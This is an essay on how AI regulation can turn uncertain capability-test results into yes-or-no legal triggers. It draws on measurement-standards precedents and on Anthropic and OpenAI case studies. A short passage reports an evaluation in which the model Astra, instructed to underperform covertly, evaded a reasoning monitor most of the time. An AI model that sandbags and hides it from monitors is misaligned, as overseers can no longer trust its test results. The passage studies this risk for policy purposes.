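|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | No | No | No |
| 45% | No | Yes | No |
| 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 62% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that scores 45% gets opposite verdicts from the last two rules, although both use the same line, test and score. The verdict depends on the burden of proof for every score between about 42% and 58%. Statistically, assigning the burden of proof means choosing which side of the line the margin falls on.

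Before running the test, a developer has to decide whether doubt will count as a "yes" or a "no". If it decides after seeing a score of 45%, it can pick the verdict it wants. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex shows the problem, because the company counted doubt about cyber capability as a "yes" and doubt about long-range autonomy as a "no".

The width of the margin should depend on how bad each of the two mistakes is. If all true scores seemed about equally likely before the test, a model that scores 42% has roughly a 5% chance of having a true score above 50%. Requiring a developer to prove safety with 95% confidence therefore treats a miss as about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, close to the ratio in the first example. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad, the margin would grow to about 15 points, and the developer would need a score of about 35% or less. The 95% level is only a convention,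 and a legislature that adopts it also adopts the ratio of about 19 to 1, perhaps without noticing.

The placement of the margin also affects how thoroughly a developer will want to test. Suppose a model's true score is 45% and its developer must prove safety. The chance of a correct "no" is about 24% with 100 tasks, 64% with 400, and 93% with 1,000, so the developer gains from running a bigger test.

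If the regulator must prove danger but the developer runs the test, the incentive reverses, and the developer could benefit from knowing less about its own model. Cutting the test to 25 tasks doubles the standard error to 10 points and raises the cut-off from about 58% to about 66%. Legislators who want the regulator to carry the burden of proof would need to set a minimum test size or give the regulator control of the test.

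### Precedents in laboratories, sport and food

Metrology, the science of measurement, has already had to deal with all these problems. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) published a guide, JCGM 106, on behalf of a joint committee of measurement and standards bodies. The guide assumes that people document and state a decision rule before they apply it.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to document its decision rule when it declares that an item meets or fails a specification. The standard doesn't impose one rule for every purpose, but UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's national accreditation body, says laboratories must take uncertainty into account. They can do this directly, such as with a guard band, or indirectly, such as by using a well-understood method that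 keeps errors small. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

JCGM 106 describes margins on both sides of a limit. ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured parts, protects the buyer with a margin inside the limit. To show that a part conforms, a supplier must by default measure it at least two standard uncertainties inside the permitted range. (A standard uncertainty plays the same role as the standard error of a test score.) If the errors follow a normal distribution, a part that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the range.

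The guide's speeding example protects the accused. A police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, the limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket. That requires a margin of 3.09 standard uncertainties, so the lowest speed at which they can issue one is

100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h.

Anti-doping rules work in a similar way. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a threshold for certain drugs and adds a margin of 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty it allows a laboratory to have. The sum is the "decision limit", and a laboratory reports a violation only above it. For salbutamol, an asthma drug, the threshold was 1.0 microgram per millilitre of urine and the decision limit was 1.2, according to WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2019), the Latvian translation of a technical document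 that WADA has since updated. If an athlete's result falls between the two figures, the laboratory reports it as negative but recommends that the authorities consider it when planning future tests.

For growth hormone, the limit comes directly from an accepted rate of false accusations. Laboratories combine two markers in the blood into a score, and according to *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse*, the decision limit is

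mean + 3.72 × standard deviation + *u*,

where *u* allows for the limited size of the reference sample. The figure 3.72 corresponds to one false positive in 10,000 tests of clean athletes. Anyone who thinks this is too strict or too lenient can say so, because the number is public.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007), which covers contaminants such as lead and mercury in food, inspectors reject a batch only if the result exceeds the limit "beyond reasonable doubt", after allowing for a margin of two standard uncertainties. If the limit is 0.10 milligrams per kilogram and the laboratory measures 0.11 with a margin of 0.02, the batch passes.

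Until recently, Dutch inspectors subtracted the measurement uncertainty from a result before comparing it with the limit, but food companies testing their own products weren't allowed to, according to RIVM, the national public health institute. A company that measured 0.11 in its own laboratory would have had to treat the batch as over the limit, while an inspector with the same result would have passed it. Since 1 April 2026, the Dutch food authority has allowed companies to subtract the uncertainty too. The old arrangement made sense if the aim was to make companies more careful in their own checks than the state had to be in proving a violation.

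| Rule | Limit | Where the verdict changes | Whom the margin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of manufactured parts | Edge of the permitted range | Two standard uncertainties inside it | The buyer |
| Speeding, in JCGM 106's example | 100 km/h | 107 km/h | The driver |
| Salbutamol in sport | 1.0 µg/ml | 1.2 µg/ml | The athlete |
| EU food inspections | Legal maximum | Two standard uncertainties above it | The food company |

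In the three cases where an authority acts against somebody, the margin favours the accused. The cost formula may explain why, since a false doping charge can end a career, and a batch of food slightly over the limit is usually not much more harmful than one slightly under it. Developers could cite these cases to argue that a regulator should have to prove a model is dangerous. But a missed capability for serious cyberattacks could do far more harm than some unnecessary monitoring, which favours putting the burden on the developer. The case for doing so is weaker when a "yes" means a halt. The EU's AI Act already places the burden on a provider that contests the compute presumption.

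Anti-doping and food rules also prevent laboratories from benefiting from imprecise measurements. WADA calculates its margin from a fixed maximum uncertainty, and a laboratory whose own uncertainty is larger doesn't meet the requirements. For methods that a food laboratory has validated itself, the European Commission caps the standard uncertainty at roughly 10% to 20% of the concentration, depending on the level, plus an allowance based on the method's detection limit. Requiring a minimum number of test tasks would similarly limit the uncertainty in AI evaluations.

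### Errors that a margin doesn't cover

JCGM 106 applies only under conditions that capability tests often fail to meet. The item must have a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value, and whoever measures it must already have corrected for every significant systematic error they recognise. A steel block has one length at a given temperature, but a model's score on a hacking test depends on its tools, prompt and time limit, so its "true score" is undefined until someone specifies all three.

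The 8-point margin in the example covers only the chance variation in which 100 tasks the tester drew. If a better set-up would raise the model's score from 40% to 60%, the developer still gets a "no", even though the rule was supposed to make it prove safety. Running 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would shrink the margin to less than one point and make the wrong answer look more precise. The margin also doesn't account for the possibility that the tasks have little to do with the danger.

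*Illustrative example.* Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a capability. If it does, and the test set-up is good, each independent attempt succeeds 20% of the time. But there is also a 10% chance that the set-up is so poor that even a capable model would always fail. The model then fails 30 times in a row. A capable model would produce that result with probability

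0.9 × 0.8^30 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

while a model without the capability would produce it every time. By Bayes' rule, the developer should now put the chance that its model is capable at 0.101/1.101, or about 9.2%. If it runs 3,000 attempts and the model fails them all, the figure falls only to 9.1%.

With the 4.8% cut-off from the first example, the developer has to answer "yes" however many times it repeats the test. It can reach a "no" only by reducing the chance that its set-up hides the capability to just under 5%. For example, it could bring in a second team with different tools or retrain the model to make sure it isn't underperforming. A second team that also had a 10% chance of missing the capability would reduce the combined chance to 1%, but only if the two teams' mistakes were unrelated. Teams that learned the same methods will probably miss some of the same things.

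A developer can also add an explicit allowance for weak elicitation. If outside users had typically raised the scores of its earlier models by 10 points within a year of release, it could lower the cut-off by another 10 points, to about 32%. That allowance would be based on only a few past models and could easily be too small for the next one. But stating it would give critics a specific number to dispute, which they lack when a framework leaves elicitation to judgment.

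### Deriving the line from a tolerable risk

In all these calculations, the line is already fixed. Somebody still has to justify starting the duties at 50% of a set of hacking tasks, or at any other level of ability. Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use a risk threshold, a limit on acceptable harm like those in aviation, to help set capability thresholds. The American aviation limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour.

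The company, or preferably a regulator, first decides which harms to count and how much risk to accept. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to those harms. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers those safeguards.

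*Illustrative example.* A regulator will accept at most $100 million a year in expected damage from attacks made with a model. Analysts expect 1,000 attempted attacks a year, of which the developer's filters let through 1%, and average damage of $100 million per success. Ten attempts get through, so the model's chance of success on each can be at most

$100 million / (10 × $100 million) = 10%.

If the test resembles a real attack, the developer needs 29 failed trials in a row to put the 95% upper bound on the success rate below 10%.

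If the filters let through 10% of attempts instead of 1%, the acceptable success rate falls to 1% and the developer needs 299 failures. Ten times as many attacks as assumed would have the same effect. A mistake about attackers or filters can therefore matter far more than the sampling error in the capability test. Unlike a line that a committee chose by intuition, the calculation at least shows which assumption to investigate.

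Because such estimates are still highly unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions and use risk thresholds only to inform them. They think fixing the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more later. But they warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. In the example, a developer could move its own capability threshold just by being more optimistic about its filters.

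Two years later, the estimates had a better theoretical basis but still no agreed method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art was. This is a problem for the EU's Code of Practice, which asks providers to use state-of-the-art methods for modelling systemic risk but doesn't define them.

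The nuclear industry's methods for estimating risk don't transfer easily to AI. Its analysts break an accident into smaller failures, assign each a probability, and combine them. This works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a plant can fail, but a general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings, and its failures can be hard to notice. Jackson and colleagues review one adaptation for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that gives bands of risk with documented assumptions instead of single probabilities. Cybersecurity's methods for estimating losses were designed with human attackers in mind and don't account for AI systems that attack autonomously or improve quickly.

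The workshop paper compares two leading proposals. One develops specific scenarios and estimates the risk of each. The other sets thresholds using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. A network can represent an attack whose later stages are possible only if the earlier ones succeed, and analysts can update it after a new test result or incident. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and well-calibrated ones are difficult to get from experts. The paper identifies open questions about both proposals but doesn't try to settle them.

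A regulator in late 2026 could therefore use a risk model to check whether a proposed capability threshold is roughly consistent with the harm it is meant to prevent, and to see which assumptions matter most. The regulator could not yet calculate a threshold that developers would have to accept as correct, so it would still have to choose the line, much as legislators chose a blood alcohol limit. It could then apply the cost ratio, the number of trials and the guard band to that line.

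## Legal designs that give the developer's doubt a place in a yes-or-no trigger

A developer may be unsure whether testers tried hard enough or what a word like "hardened" covers. A statute can specify in advance what the developer must do about such doubts, though neither it nor a statistical margin can resolve them. Legislators could write such a rule in at least five ways. Companies have already tried several in their own frameworks, and Europe's Code of Practice contains parts of three.

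### Counting "cannot rule out" as yes

Under the strictest rule, a developer that can't show its model lacks the capability must act as though the model has it.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, let staff keep a model under ordinary safeguards only if they showed that it was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even after outsiders made foreseeable improvements to it. They had to map the ways someone could do harm with the model and give strong evidence from tests that it lacked the skills. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from it, and forecast how far scores would rise before the next round of testing. If they couldn't make this case, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

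In May 2025, Anthropic switched on level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, although it had not determined that it did. The threshold for these protections was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better on related tasks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic said it might return to level 2 if further testing was reassuring.

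The precaution was practical partly because Anthropic had prepared for it. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to give its next, most advanced model stronger protections whether or not the tests required them, so that staff could practise. The narrow scope of the new filters, which at first covered only biological weapons, also helped.

OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt fifteen months later, at a level where a "yes" has much heavier consequences. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The next day it announced this conclusion, along with isolated testing environments, tighter limits on the model's network and tool access, stronger protection for its weights, and plans for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it.

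OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development at the Critical level, but the company paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI could argue that the partial pause satisfied the framework, because the promised halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI, a significant number of workloads had yet to meet the new requirements on 18 August.

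The company applied the same rule on a smaller scale in its monitoring. When the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 1 September, OpenAI changed its answer from "cannot rule out" to "yes". Its system card gives the evidence, along with several facts that weaken it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, is Astra's predecessor.

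| Test | Astra's result | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses | Full marks | Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training, and in one task it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead |
| A newer version with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | Far more successes than Sol, with two previously unknown flaws used along the way | Only 20 flaws |
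| Sandbox Bench: 22 challenges modelled on internal systems | 10 solved, against Sol's 1 | OpenAI doesn't rely on these components alone for security |
| Attack on a widely used browser | A working attack after 29 hours | The build lacked some protections; Astra needed 12 more hours for the official release |
| Attack on a hardened operating system | Full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours | The attacker must already have an account on the machine |
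| Tests by Irregular, an outside security lab | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against Sol's 34 | No success against fully hardened targets, and none of the seven hardest challenges solved |

The browser and operating-system tests look like the strongest evidence. OpenAI's experts supervised them for safety but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. A company that wanted a "no" could have used the same results to argue for one. OpenAI had less to gain from that argument because it had already treated its doubt as a "yes".

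OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A Critical verdict therefore did not keep the model off the market, but it did change what most customers could do with it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept attack code under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

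The developer is the party most able to exploit this design, because it decides which of its doubts count. In biology, Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for the High level, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four tests for the Critical level, and OpenAI answered "no" for that level, although the company called those thresholds preliminary.

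Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how the test is scored. On one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI cautiously used the higher figure, but a law that didn't specify how to score refusals would let another developer use the lower one.

A company that answers "yes" only as a precaution can still say that its model never "reached" the level, and so avoid other promises that apply once a model does. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused by the distinction between a model reaching level 3 and being treated as if it had, and asked whether it meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment. A statute could prevent this by stating that a model treated as having reached a level counts as having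 reached it for every duty.

### Requiring a safety margin

A margin rule requires a developer to stay some distance below the line. The European Commission's Code of Practice takes this approach. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires providers to divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", though they may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so there is always a next line to compare it with.

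The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the answer is yes. The margin must be "appropriate" and must allow for three kinds of doubt:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment;
- testers may have elicited too little, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate before;
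- safeguards may fail, or people may get around them.

This margin is much broader than a guard band for sampling error, and it has no numerical value. The AI Office could use the reference to past accuracy to set one, by asking providers to base the margin on how much capability users had drawn out of their earlier models.

When a provider can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't be, it must add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding. In the meantime, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary. The duty therefore applies before the risk becomes unacceptable, but only if the provider is honest about how it expects its models to develop.

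The provider also chooses the tiers, the tolerance and the margin, which is a clear weakness. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that the provider must at least choose its tiers and criteria in advance, so it can't relax them just before a release. It can revise its framework between releases, but it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Office can therefore see changes to the thresholds even when the public can't.

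The first draft of California's SB 1047, from February 2024, would have put a safety margin into law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained, others that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications.

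A developer could escape most of the bill's duties by making the determination but had to comply if it was too unsure to make it, so doubt counted against it. Because of the margin, this applied even to models that might only come close to having the capability. But the developer had to decide before training, when it had only forecasts. The draft also left room for dispute because it used "reasonable" and "reasonably" without saying how sure a developer had to be. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the "confidence threshold for safety" among the provisions that opponents misrepresented.

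Legislators removed the determination in two steps. The April text of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed it a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test almost word for word. The new name was more accurate because the finding excused a developer from duties without certifying that its model was safe. In June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed eliminating the exemption as part of a package meant to "clarify and strengthen" the bill.

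The rest of the package suggests why. It added outside audits from 2028 and let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The state would decide which models to cover, and developers could no longer declare their own models harmless. That made the bill easier to enforce, but some supporters regretted the change because developers of large models that nobody considered dangerous would now have to meet the full duties. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no developer ever had to apply either version.

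### Putting a warning line below the main one

A developer can also deal with doubt at a lower level of capability, where a mistake does less harm. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the critical capability levels in its framework. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, but doesn't yet have to apply the full safeguards. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

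Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 with a yellow line and a red line. A developer may release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. Between the lines, it must strengthen safeguards and control access. Beyond the red line, it must suspend development or release. When the laboratory tested recent models, it found none past a red line, but in biology and chemistry it could not rule out that most of them were past the yellow line. Because that doubt concerned the yellow line, the framework called for controlled access rather than suspension.

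Anthropic's 2025 policy included a checkpoint that made it easier to show that a model was below the policy's two thresholds for automating AI research. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Staff could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model couldn't independently complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do those tasks can't replace the researcher, and the tasks are much easier to test. Once a model could do these tasks, Anthropic had to start testing for the thresholds themselves and publish an update on its progress. It also aimed to have level 3 security in place, or nearly so, by then.

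A warning line gives the developer time to prepare and means that serious testing starts before anyone needs the answer, though it doesn't resolve the doubtful case at the main line. The European Commission gets a similar benefit by asking providers, in its Code, to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

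The gap between the yellow line and the red line has to be larger than the progress a developer is likely to make between tests. Anthropic's policy required a fuller assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. Such a schedule can still fail when progress is uneven. Astra solved ten times as many Sandbox Bench challenges as its predecessor, so a model could plausibly pass both lines in one generation.

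A developer could exploit the design by setting the warning line too close to the main line to give useful notice. It could also leave a model between the two lines for years, telling the public that the model hasn't crossed the main line and never running the harder tests. A law would need to set a deadline for starting those tests.

### Accepting "undetermined", with a deadline

None of the AI laws in force in Europe or California lets a developer formally answer that it doesn't know. A legislature could allow that answer, attach interim duties to it, and set a deadline for resolving the doubt.

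American chemicals law already works roughly this way. The Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it makes a new chemical. The agency normally has 90 days to reach one of several findings, including that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it probably doesn't, or that there is too little information to tell. In the last case, the agency must restrict the chemical by order as far as necessary to protect people and the environment. The company can't start production until the agency decides, so it gains nothing from a lack of evidence.

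The AI version would need interim duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. OpenAI's controls of 7 August are a reasonable template: isolating the model, monitoring it, restricting access and bringing in outside testers. Such duties are a compromise between acting too early and acting too late. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in an analysis of later legislation, quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may make it impossible to reduce the harm.

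The right deadline depends on the capability. OpenAI took 25 days to go from doubt to a verdict on Astra's cyber capability, and Anthropic's 2025 policy set a target of about a month for a decision, so a 60-day limit seems workable for cybersecurity. A deadline for biology is harder to set because laboratory trials can take longer than the time between model releases. A law might allow six months for biology if the developer starts a specified study at once.

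What happens when time runs out matters even more. The developer would gain by testing slowly if an unresolved case became a "no", whereas a default of "yes" would give it a good reason to test well. The second design would amount to treating "cannot rule out" as a "yes" after a grace period.

More testing can't resolve every case. Suppose the line is a 50% success rate and the developer uses the 95% margins from the earlier arithmetic. With 100 tasks, any score between about 42% and 58% leaves the verdict undetermined. With 400 tasks the range is about 46% to 54%, and with 1,600 it is about 48% to 52%. But if a model's true rate is exactly 50%, its score will fall inside the range about 90% of the time, however many tasks the developer runs, because the margin shrinks along with the random error. The law therefore needs a default answer for undetermined cases as well as a deadline.

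A developer could abuse the deadline by answering "undetermined", then altering the model slightly to restart the waiting period. Legislators could prevent this by copying the European rule that treats all versions from one large training run as a single model. A regulator could also abuse the design by delaying a product indefinitely without proving anything against it. The Environmental Protection Agency has often missed its 90-day deadline, and companies have had to wait. If the regulator has to approve the developer's answer, it should have a deadline too.

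### Filing the verdict with its confidence and reasons

In the last design, the developer still answers "yes" or "no", and the duty depends only on that answer, so the statute keeps a definite trigger. The developer also files a statement telling the regulator how confident it is and why. For example, it might report a "no" with 97% confidence and add that its testers had only two weeks and no access to the best commercial hacking tools.

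Such a filing should state separately how likely the developer thinks the capability is and how much confidence it has in the evidence, as American intelligence analysts do for their judgements. A developer might put the chance of a capability at 3% after months of testing, or after a quick look at some old benchmarks. The regulator would want to know which, because the second estimate could change a lot after a week of better tests.

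The nearest existing legal practice is again in the EU, where a provider must send the AI Office a report justifying why a model's risks are acceptable before placing it on the market. The report includes details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions may be the most useful part because they express doubt in a form that an official can check a year later, such as "This assumes that nobody can fine-tune the model." But the European Commission lets providers express risk in words such as "moderate" as well as in numbers, so a report can comply and still be vague.

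OpenAI's system card shows that a company can publish evidence against its own verdict. OpenAI reported that Irregular failed to break into fully hardened targets, and warned that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might be inflated. Britain's AI Security Institute also included caveats in its contribution to the card. It found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take humans about 31 minutes without writing out its reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before and that the institute's testing time had been short. The card gives no probability that the Critical verdict is right, but a law could require one.

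A regulator could use the filings to decide which "no" verdicts to retest first and order a new test when one of the stated conditions fails.

The developer could exploit the design by filing "no, with low confidence". It would escape the duties, and if something went wrong it could say that it had given warning. A minimum confidence for "no" would close this gap. If the law requires a "yes" whenever the chance of the capability is above 5%, the regulator can reject "no, 80% confident" without running any tests, because that answer implies a 20% chance. To file "no", the developer would have to claim at least 95% confidence, which it could still do without justification if nobody asked for the evidence.

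### Would every verdict become a precautionary "yes"?

If doubt counts as "yes" and developers are always in doubt, every model may end up with the same label. There are already signs of this. In September 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest and fastest model in its range, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had expected something similar, warning in a footnote to its 2025 policy of a possibly long period when it couldn't rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

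The problem could get worse as models become better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that chose to underperform covertly. The test doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to. But read literally, "cannot rule out" would now cover almost any capability that a model fails to show.

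Developers haven't read it literally. Astra received a "no" for Critical capability in biology and for High capability in AI self-improvement, and Luna stayed below Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic ruled out level 4 for Claude Opus 4, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, did not approach the level 3 thresholds. The labels therefore still separate models, at least at the higher levels. To preserve that separation, a statute should state how much doubt is enough to trigger it, because a rule that requires certainty would give every model the same label.

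A routine "yes" is also still useful. If nearly every new model gets the High label, customers learn little from it, but the filters and security controls that come with it still work. The label's power as a warning to governments, which Anthropic had already found weak, does decline. Regulators could preserve some of that power by publishing two versions of "yes", one for a demonstrated capability and one for a capability that the developer couldn't rule out. Both would carry the same immediate duties.

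A law could also make a precautionary "yes" expire unless the developer renews it every year with new evidence. Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw its extra protections from Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change Astra's High rating in biology. Annual renewal would make such reconsideration mandatory and give developers a reason to pay for the slow studies that might clear their models.

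### Would developers hide their doubt?

A developer that owes something for admitting doubt has a reason not to admit it. Suppose an admission costs *D* in delays and safeguards, while concealment brings a penalty *F* with probability *q*. A developer that cares only about money will hide its doubt whenever

*D* > *q* × *F*.

If *D* is $50 million, concealment would pay under California's maximum of $1 million per violation even if the state were certain to discover it, unless the state could prove dozens of violations. At the European maximum, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a $600 million fine, and concealment would stop paying once the chance of discovery exceeded about 8%. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the penalty in both places, but judging by these figures, a state with small fines shouldn't attach expensive duties to an admission of doubt.

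Legislators can reduce *D* by protecting honest reports. The Code of Practice already states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and a statute could apply the same principle when a developer admits doubt in a filing. An early version of SB 1047 excused a good-faith error about the exemption if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

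American aviation has used this approach since the 1970s. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can generally avoid a penalty by reporting the event within ten days to a programme run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law would need similar limits. Without them, a developer could admit doubt about every capability and claim protection for whatever happened next. The law should protect only the admission itself, and only while the developer carries out the interim duties.

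Legislators can also raise *q* by requiring developers to keep their test logs and any written disagreement among staff, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody was unsure. Auditors can compare those records with the confidence the developer filed, and employees with whistleblower protection can report a missing memo. The penalty for concealing doubt should be well above the cost of the interim duties and above the penalty for an honest mistake.

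These measures won't catch a developer that avoids doubt by not looking for it, because its records will contain nothing to conceal. Only minimum testing requirements can adequately address this, and they have to cover elicitation as well as the number of tasks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their doubts voluntarily, and OpenAI did so within a day. This is encouraging, but both companies had written the consequences themselves and could change them. If a statute had required them to stop training for months, the same disclosure would have hurt them much more. A statute would therefore be safer if it attached lighter duties to doubt than to a demonstrated capability, even though the model may be equally dangerous in both cases.

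Legislators could combine these designs. For instance, crossing a warning line could trigger testing. The verdict could be "undetermined" during the weeks of testing and change to "yes" if the doubt remained at the deadline.

| Design | How doubt enters | Duty it sets off | Who could exploit it | Where it has a precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" counts as yes | The developer can't show that the capability is absent | The safeguards for a "yes" | A developer that chooses which doubts count | Claude Opus 4 in 2025; Astra in 2026 |
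| Safety margin | The developer must stay some distance below the line | Restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, reassess | A provider that sets its own margin | EU Code of Practice; first draft of SB 1047 |
| Warning line | The developer answers an easier question earlier | Fuller testing and preparation | A developer that puts the two lines too close together | Google DeepMind; Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI; Anthropic's 2025 policy |
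| "Undetermined" | The developer gives it as a formal answer | Interim controls, then a "yes" at the deadline | A developer that restarts the clock; a regulator that stalls | US chemicals law |
| Verdict with stated confidence | The developer files it beside the verdict | Whatever the verdict requires, with a retest if confidence is low | A developer that adjusts the figure to suit the verdict | In part, the reports that EU providers file |
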